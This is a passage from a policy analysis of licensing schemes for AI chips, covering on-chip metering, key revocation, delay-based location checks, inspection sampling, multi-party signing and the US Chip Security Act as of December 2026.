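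An AI chip's enclosure must also let out a lot of heat and cause very few false alarms. If each enclosure gave one false alarm a century, 100,000 chips would have about 1,000 a year. If the enclosure destroyed its chip at every alarm, this would cost the owner about $30 million a year at $30,000 a chip. An enclosure that only recorded the alarm for an inspector would cost the owner much less, but it would leave the chip working after a real attack.

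#### Comparing several meters

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that a chip could track several quantities at once, so that an attacker would have to falsify all of them consistently. For example, a regulator would have reason to suspect tampering if a chip reported very few operations but high energy use.

Some of these measurements could come from outside the chip. Suppose 10,000 H100s report that they worked at full power for half a week and had no program loaded for the rest. At 700 watts each when busy and 72 when idle, they should have used about 650 megawatt-hours. If they had worked at full power all week, they would have used nearly 1,180, and an electricity meter on the building would show the difference.

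The comparison would be much less useful for finding a few altered chips. If only 500 of the 10,000 had secretly run all week, the total would rise by about 4 per cent, which ordinary changes in workload could hide. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring falsely identifies AI training, so regulators do not yet know how large a discrepancy should worry them. The external meter would need protection too. Baker and colleagues see such sensors as a separate layer of verification that states could add to existing data centres, but they say engineers still have to solve several technical problems.

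#### Withdrawing a key

If the issuer learned that someone had copied a chip's key, it could revoke the key by rejecting every later report signed with it. The chip would receive no more licences and, if its meter was intact, could do at most two more weeks' work under a two-week ceiling.

The licence ledger could help the issuer notice a copied key. The highest licence number a chip has redeemed can never fall, so if one report gave 14 and a later one gave 13, at least one must be false. A careful forger would avoid this mistake, but that would be harder if different people held the real chip and the copied key.

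Revocation works well for one chip but not for a whole product line. If a flaw exposed the keys of every H100, revoking them all would also stop every honest owner. New firmware might close the flaw, but it could not replace keys fused in at manufacture. Ansari notes a similar weakness in cryptographic methods built into hardware, which owners can replace only by buying new chips. The issuer might have to keep accepting reports from the affected chips and inspect their owners more often.

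O'Gara and colleagues expect the rapid replacement of AI chips to limit the damage from a successful attack. If chips stay in use for about three years and each new generation fixes known flaws, an attacker has to keep finding new ones. They also suggest varying the security design from chip to chip, so that one successful method would work on only some of them.

### A true report from the wrong place

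Even if all these protections work, an owner can still mislead the issuer by relaying true reports from chips that are somewhere else. If the cloud company in the earlier examples secretly sold 2,000 of its 10,000 chips to a buyer in a forbidden country and relayed their reports, the issuer would keep signing licences for all 10,000, unaware that the buyer controlled some of them. The ledger would still accurately record the work the chips had done.

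To discover this, the issuer needs to know where each chip should be and have a way of checking that it is there.

#### A register of chips

The US government has no complete registry of each chip's identity, owner and approved location. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS's export records show cumulative shipments, not what is currently in a building. CNAS (2025) proposed that BIS require notification of exports, re-exports and changes of ownership, which would fill part of the gap.

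A licensing scheme would produce much of this register as a by-product. An owner can't get licences for a chip without giving the issuer the chip's identity, so every working chip under the scheme should be in the ledger. The issuer would still have to add an address for each chip and confirm it independently, since the company that diverted 2,000 chips would keep giving the old address.

#### Timing a chip's reply

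In a delay-based location check, a server at a known location sends a chip a nonce, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the round trip. No signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after four milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server.

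Real signals are slower, because light in an optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, and indirect routes and busy equipment add delay. The check can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but a slow reply does not prove that it is far away. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could treat an unexplained delay as suspicious, since an honest owner would normally want a fast reply.

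This would make the secret relay much harder. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shanghai would need at least about 25 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, however good the connection. The ordinary licence report has no tight time limit, because a proof-of-use scheme can allow days for a reply. The issuer would have to run the two checks separately.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), found this approach less precise than satellite positioning but harder to fake, and software-only versions feasible and fairly cheap. Drawing on the same work, Avellar and Grunewald put the cost at under $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers.

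Reply times give only a rough location. A chip that replies in one millisecond could be up to 150 kilometres away, too far for a regulator to tell which side of a nearby border it is on. Attackers could target the servers, and an owner with a fast private line could make chips seem closer than they are if the regulator assumes ordinary internet speeds. Regulators could avoid the last problem by using the speed of light as the limit, but the result would be less precise. The method also cannot track chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it does not suit data centres with no outside connection, although couriers could deliver chip licences to those.

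Location checks also depend on the chip's signing key staying secret. If the owner copied the key to a computer in Singapore, that computer could answer in time while the chip worked in Shanghai. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying the chip by small physical differences in its hardware rather than by its key. Their prototype recognised chips it had seen before with up to 100 per cent accuracy, but only in small-scale tests.

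People in the industry publicly disagree about whether location checks are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, told lawmakers in March 2026 that the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements were untested and might be infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia had privately said it could meet the requirements (Bot Mutiny, *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine. Foster's account is second-hand, but it fits with Nvidia's work on its own location check.

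#### Two assessments of the options

In a 2026 report, researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) assessed whether ways of locating AI chips were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria. Video inspections, inventory software, satellite positioning and mailing chips to an inspector did not meet the security criterion.

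The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. CSET concluded that the best system would probably combine delay-based checks with a small number of inspections. But Feldgoise also said that delay-based checks had serious limitations and that nobody could know how much smuggling they would deter. The simulations only compared ways of finding diverted chips. For licence accounting, inspectors would also have to look for altered meters, which timing checks can't detect.

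Avellar and Grunewald studied methods that regulators could introduce within about a year. They too rated on-site inspections and delay-based checks "high" for effectiveness, meaning that even a well-resourced, state-linked adversary would struggle to evade them. They rated video inspections "medium", partly because AI can now generate convincing live video, and rated checks of export documents "low". These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not test results.

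The two assessments differ on random return requests, in which the regulator picks chips by serial number and the owner has perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Avellar and Grunewald gave this method a "high" rating, while CSET doubted its security. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in which operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults, and argue that data centres could easily handle a few more removals. CSET's doubts seem justified if the owner has 48 hours, which is long enough to fly a chip in from another country. A shorter deadline would help, as would asking for many chips at once.

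### How many chips to inspect

An inspector cannot examine every chip in a large data centre, but a random sample can be surprisingly effective. Suppose the registry lists *N* chips at a site, *m* of them are missing, and the inspector asks to see *n* chosen at random. The chance of finding at least one missing chip is approximately

1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

The term in brackets is the chance that any one chosen chip is present. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that all *n* chosen chips are present. The following table applies this to a site with 10,000 registered chips.

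| Chips missing | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 89% | 99.9% | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 500 | 40% | 79% | 99% | Almost certain |
| 100 | 10% | 26% | 64% | 95% |
| 10 | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

If the cloud company had sold 2,000 of its chips, an inspector who checked only 30 would almost certainly find out. Even if only a tenth of a company's chips were missing, a sample of 30 would include at least one missing chip 96 per cent of the time. Large diversions do seem to occur. Epoch AI cites a Bloomberg investigation suggesting that a Singaporean cloud provider had tens of thousands fewer chips in its Malaysian data centres than it had imported.

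Small diversions are much harder to find, but repeated visits help. With 100 chips missing, one inspection of 100 chips has a 64 per cent chance of finding the problem. Four such inspections in a year, each with a new random sample, together have a 98 per cent chance. The size of the site makes little difference. At a site with 100,000 chips and 1 per cent missing, a sample of 300 would still have a 95 per cent chance of finding the problem.

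The calculation assumes that the owner cannot predict the sample and that the inspector can recognise a fake. In 2026, US prosecutors alleged that three men connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro had conspired to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial numbers, to deceive inspectors. If such copies fooled an inspector half the time, sampling 300 chips when 1 per cent were missing would reveal the diversion in 78 per cent of inspections instead of 95 per cent.

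Attestation can help an inspector confirm a chip's identity. Avellar and Grunewald suggest having the chip sign a message while switched on, which an empty copy could not do. The inspector should first disconnect the server from any network, because a copy with a working connection could forward the message to the real chip elsewhere.

The same arithmetic applies to altered chips, but checking a chip for tampering may be much harder than confirming that the chip is present. If inspectors had to cut chips open, a sample of 300 would destroy about $9 million of hardware at $30,000 each. If the chips had tamper-evident enclosures, inspectors might only need to look at a seal or run a quick electronic test.

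Random sampling can reveal missing or altered chips only at sites the inspector knows about. Avellar and Grunewald point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose early inspections focused on individual facilities and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme in the late 1980s. The agency later began to consider a wider range of information about each country. For AI, Baker and colleagues propose national intelligence, staff interviews and whistleblower programmes as further layers of verification. These could reveal a hidden data centre whose owner had disabled the meters and never asked for another licence.

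## Who issues licences and whether chips will carry the mechanism

The issuer in a chip licensing scheme could stop a company's AI chips by not answering its requests for new licences. The chips would stop when their stockpile of licences ran out, whether the issuer had refused a request, lost it or temporarily closed. A regulator that wants to close a factory, by contrast, normally has to issue an order, give reasons and perhaps defend them in court.

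A law could limit this power by setting the issuer a deadline for each reply and giving owners a right of appeal. But owners might get little protection if the United States built licensing on its export control law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most decisions made under it from the usual rules for court review of government agencies. Huizenga's June 2026 amendment, which would add the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill, applies the same exemption to its own rules. Even with a right of appeal, a case could easily take longer than a two-week stockpile would last.

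### Four possible issuers

CNAS's 2024 proposal left open whether the manufacturer or a regulator would renew a chip's licence. Later proposals add international bodies and groups of governments as candidates. The following comparison is an inference from how the designs work.

| Issuer | Who could block renewal | If a signatory does not answer | One stolen signing key | One destroyed signing key |
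|---|---|---|---|---|
| National regulator | One government | All chips under the scheme eventually stop | The thief can license any chip | No new licences until chips accept a new key |
| Chip maker | The company, or a government with power over it | The same | The same | The same, but the company can issue the new key itself |
| Treaty body | A majority, or any member with a veto | Chips stop in every member country | The same | The same |
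| Group that signs jointly | Enough members to leave too few signatures | Chips keep running if enough others sign | Not enough to license a chip, if the rule requires two signatures | The other members can still sign, unless all must |

A national regulator would be the simplest choice for chips in its own country, where it already has legal authority. Foreign owners would depend on a government they did not elect, and on its ability to stay open. The US government shutdown of October and November 2025 lasted 43 days, about three times as long as a two-week stockpile of licences would last. Congress would have to ensure that staff kept signing licences during a shutdown.

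A chip maker already has much of what a licence issuer needs, including a record of each chip's public key. But it would earn money from the customers it might have to cut off, and it could withhold licences in a dispute over an unpaid bill. It might also lose interest, as Intel apparently did with its own licensing scheme, and AI chips would then stop working unless someone else took over signing the licences.

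If a treaty body's members must vote to renew licences, a deadlock stops the chips. The body could instead have staff renew licences automatically until members vote for a halt, which would keep the chips running through a deadlock. A government that feared losing its computing would want automatic renewal, and one that feared a rival's training run would want renewal to require a vote.

### A two-of-three signing rule

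A group of issuers could require several members to sign each licence. The chip could store every member's public key and count the valid signatures. Alternatively, the members could use threshold cryptography, in which each holds a share of one private key and a set number of them can together produce an ordinary signature. The chip would then need only one public key.

If a licence needs signatures from *m* of a group's *n* members, any *n* − *m* + 1 members can block it by refusing to sign. A thief needs *m* keys to forge a licence, and the group can lose up to *n* − *m* keys and still issue one.

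| Signatures required | Refusals that cause a halt | Stolen keys needed for a forgery | Keys the group can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 of 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 of 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Suppose an American regulator, a Chinese regulator and an international agency license the 10,000-chip data centre, and each licence needs signatures from two of the three. Licences are issued weekly, and each chip can stockpile at most two weeks' worth. The Chinese regulator suspects a secret training run and refuses to sign, but the American regulator and the agency sign, so the chips keep working. If the agency also refuses, the American regulator can't renew the licences alone, and chips running continuously stop within two weeks.

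Suppose instead that the agency's computers fail for three weeks. The two regulators can still renew every licence, but both must now sign, so either can halt the chips alone. If the Chinese regulator refuses throughout the outage, the chips run out of licences after at most two weeks and sit idle for at least the third week. The company loses about 1.7 million chip-hours, although only one of the three members wanted a halt.

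A member that wanted a halt would therefore have a reason to sabotage another member's computers. A larger stockpile would protect the company, but it would also delay a halt that two members had agreed on.

Two-of-three signing tolerates ordinary faults well. If each member is available 99 per cent of the time and their failures are independent, the group averages less than three hours of downtime a year. A single issuer would average nearly four days, and a group that needed all three signatures about 11 days. The advantage shrinks if the members share software or a network that can fail for all of them at once.

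The rule also leaves the third member unprotected if the other two work together. The American regulator and the agency could secretly sign extra licences for American data centres, and the chips would accept them. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this but would give each member a veto over everyone's computing.

### Stolen and destroyed keys

A thief with the issuer's private key could start chips but would have no direct way to stop them, because an offline chip receives no commands to halt. Owners whom the issuer had cut off would benefit most. The issuer's ledger would not show the forged licences, and an owner who used them would have no reason to send any more reports.

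Even a large technology company can have a signing key stolen. In 2023 hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft key to read email at 22 organisations, including the US Commerce Department, BIS's parent department. Microsoft could stop accepting the key on its own servers, but a licence issuer would have to persuade chip owners to install firmware with a new public key, and those using forged licences would refuse.

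If someone destroyed every copy of the issuer's private key, honest owners would suffer most. Their chips would run only until their stockpiled licences ran out. Under Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer could then restore the chips with an update containing a new public key. Petrie's later embedded off-switch fixes the public key in the chip's wiring, so the chips would become useless unless they also contained a spare key. The data centre in the example would then lose 10,000 chips worth $300 million.

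Backup copies reduce this risk but give thieves more places to look. ICANN, which coordinates internet domain names, has the same problem with the key that secures the top level of the naming system. It keeps copies at two guarded sites, and at least three of a site's seven appointed officers must be present to use the copy there. In February 2020 a faulty safe delayed a signing ceremony by four days, but this caused no disruption because each ceremony produces signatures for the following three months. A chip-licence issuer that worked three months ahead would be just as hard to disrupt, but it would need three months to halt anything.

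Under Petrie's firmware design, the manufacturer can replace the licence issuer, because it signs the firmware that contains the issuer's public key. If the United States and China agreed to sign all licences jointly, Nvidia, an American company subject to American law, could still sign an update that accepted only American licences. To make the agreement binding, the two governments would also need joint control of firmware updates.

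### Objections to chips that can be stopped

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, stated the company's position in an August 2025 blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", and that these would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". A back door is a hidden way past a product's security, and a kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable the product.

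Supporters of licensing can reply that a published licence check is not hidden and gives nobody access to the owner's data. Hackers could not use a stolen signing key to switch off other people's chips, but they could switch them off by destroying the key or keeping the issuer offline for long enough. New firmware might also contain flaws. Reber's warning is therefore weaker against licensing than against a switch that works by remote command, but owners would still depend on a system they could not control.

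The Semiconductor Industry Association objects to the Chip Security Act's tracking requirements as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America reported Representative Foster as saying that Nvidia's representatives reacted in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing.

Nvidia's later behaviour makes Foster's account more believable. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its data-centre GPUs to show where the chips are, using its Fleet Intelligence software, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The requirement covers only location, and the association's doubts would apply more strongly to licensing, since nobody has yet built a working prototype of a secure on-chip meter.

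Chinese officials have objected both to possible off-switches and to American chip controls in general. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back-door risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking and claims that remote shutdown technology was already mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later, Beijing denounced plans to add the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the defence bill (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It was objecting to the three bills as a package, not specifically to off-switches.

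Joint signing could partly answer China's objection by giving it a say in every renewal. China would still have to trust chips designed by an American company and firmware that the company could replace. Other countries might have similar worries about an American issuer, and some buyers might choose Chinese chips instead.

Security researchers raised a related objection to "trusted computing", which computer companies promoted in the early 2000s. It used secure boot and attestation to prove to outsiders what software a PC was running. One expected use was digital rights management (DRM), which restricts what buyers can do with films, music and games. Ross Anderson, a security researcher at the University of Cambridge, warned that whoever controlled the system would acquire "a huge amount of power". Chip licensing invites comparison with trusted computing because it also protects a device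 against its owner.

DRM has often failed. In December 2010 hackers showed that a mistake in Sony's signatures let them calculate the private key for PlayStation 3 software, after which owners could run programs Sony had not approved. Chip licensing has one advantage over DRM, because a physical attack on one AI chip frees only that chip, whereas everyone can share a film once somebody has removed its protection. But this advantage disappears if the attacker finds a stolen key or a firmware flaw that works on every chip, as the PlayStation hackers did.

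#### Whether secure chips would sell more widely

Supporters of chip security also say it could help exporters. The May 2025 version of the US House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* suggests that better detection of smuggling could allow more flexible export controls and "streamlined and larger shipments" to partner countries. The argument should be stronger for chips that need licences to run, because a regulator could eventually stop them if it came to regret the sale.

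Buyers would need some assurance that they would get this benefit. Huizenga's amendment only asks the Commerce Department to recommend any changes to export controls that would give more flexibility for secured chips, and does not require it to approve any extra sales. The AI Diffusion rule was more specific, since it would have let BIS double a country's chip quota in return for assurances from its government. A similar offer would give a foreign company a reason to accept an off-switch if the extra chips were worth more than the risk of losing the use of all of them.

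### The Chip Security Act in December 2026

The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026 as a measure against smuggling, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026). Bill Huizenga's office reported in *Bipartisan Huizenga Legislation to Curb AI Chip Smuggling Passes Committee* that the vote was 42–0.

On 8 December, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which would tighten limits on China's access to AI chips. The House could vote on it that week, according to Shepardson and Freifeld's *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (2026). *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that the bill includes language from the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills. Senate Banking Committee chairman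 Tim Scott had signalled support for the chip bills on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced AI chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism could be a periodic inspection or a location check, for example, so it need not be part of the chip. The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, which would give a future licence issuer much of the register it needed. Rehman (2026), a blogger with no legal background, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that this record is optional, and objects that "periodic" inspections need not be random, so an owner might have time to prepare for them.

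Huizenga's June amendment keeps the one-year deadline but is weaker in places. Under the committee's version, the final rule would include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, while the amendment says only that the rule "may" include one. The amendment would also let the Commerce Secretary waive any of the requirements if they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness and were inconsistent with national security, and if other export powers had not dealt adequately with competing foreign chips.

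The following table shows when each step would be due if Congress enacted the June wording in December 2026.

| Step | Time allowed | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | July 2027 |
| Proposed regulations | 270 days | September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required for exports | One year | December 2027 |
| First assessment of stronger mechanisms | Two years | December 2028 |
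| Any requirement for stronger mechanisms | Two years after the assessment | December 2030 |

The department could move faster than these upper limits. According to Rehman, the original May 2025 bill allowed 180 days for the first mechanisms and one year for the assessment.

The August 2025 version of the Act, the US House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), contains much the same clause on kill switches as the June 2026 amendment. Neither version obliges the department to require licences that can disable a chip, and neither forbids them. The June amendment also leaves the department's other enforcement powers untouched. Both drafts predate the December text, so the wording that Congress enacts may differ.

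The stronger mechanisms are the most likely route from this Act to licensing. The department would have to study ways to prevent "unauthorized use" of exported chips, and could later require those it found appropriate. A chip licence would prevent unauthorised use, but opponents would surely argue that the clause on kill switches showed Congress did not intend to allow such licences. A new law would give a government that wanted them a stronger legal basis.

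Newsroom America reported that Foster intended to introduce a stricter bill in the new year that would require licences to operate advanced GPUs, with the licence verified before a chip could connect. That would be much closer to chip licensing than anything in the Chip Security Act. Newsroom America did not say who would issue the licences, whether they would limit the amount of computing or how long they would last.

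### Chips already sold

A law that applied only to new chips would leave existing ones running without licences. The Chip Security Act has a similar gap because it covers a chip only when someone exports it, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country. An older chip could come under the rules when its foreign owner sold it, but not if it stayed with the same owner. The rules would not cover any chip in the United States.

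New sales would quickly reduce the older chips' share of computing capacity. If the capacity sold doubled every year, every new chip needed licences and no old chip was retired, then new chips would provide half of all capacity after one year and seven eighths after three. But the remaining eighth could still be dangerous. If it included a million H100s, they could together perform a training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three days at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

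Petrie's design could bring some existing chips into the scheme through a firmware update, but their owners would have to install it. Few would willingly give a regulator the power to stop their machines. A government could require the update in its own country and ask data centres for signed reports of their firmware versions. It would have less power over owners abroad, who would need some other reason to install the update.

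Access to new chips is probably the strongest incentive to update old ones. If a company with 10,000 old chips wanted to buy 20,000 faster ones, its export licence could require it to update the old chips first. Nvidia could also make the update a condition of technical support or new software, as it is now doing with location checks for foreign cloud companies. Owners who refused would gradually lose security fixes and compatibility with new programs, though a large AI developer might be able to write its own software.

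A government could instead buy old chips and destroy them, or give updated chips a larger allowance. It would have to act early, because chips that needed no licence would become more valuable as a halt seemed more likely. A company that expected a halt might pay more for an old H100 than for a faster chip that would stop working during one. Smugglers, who already avoid official support and export licences, would have the least reason to install the update.
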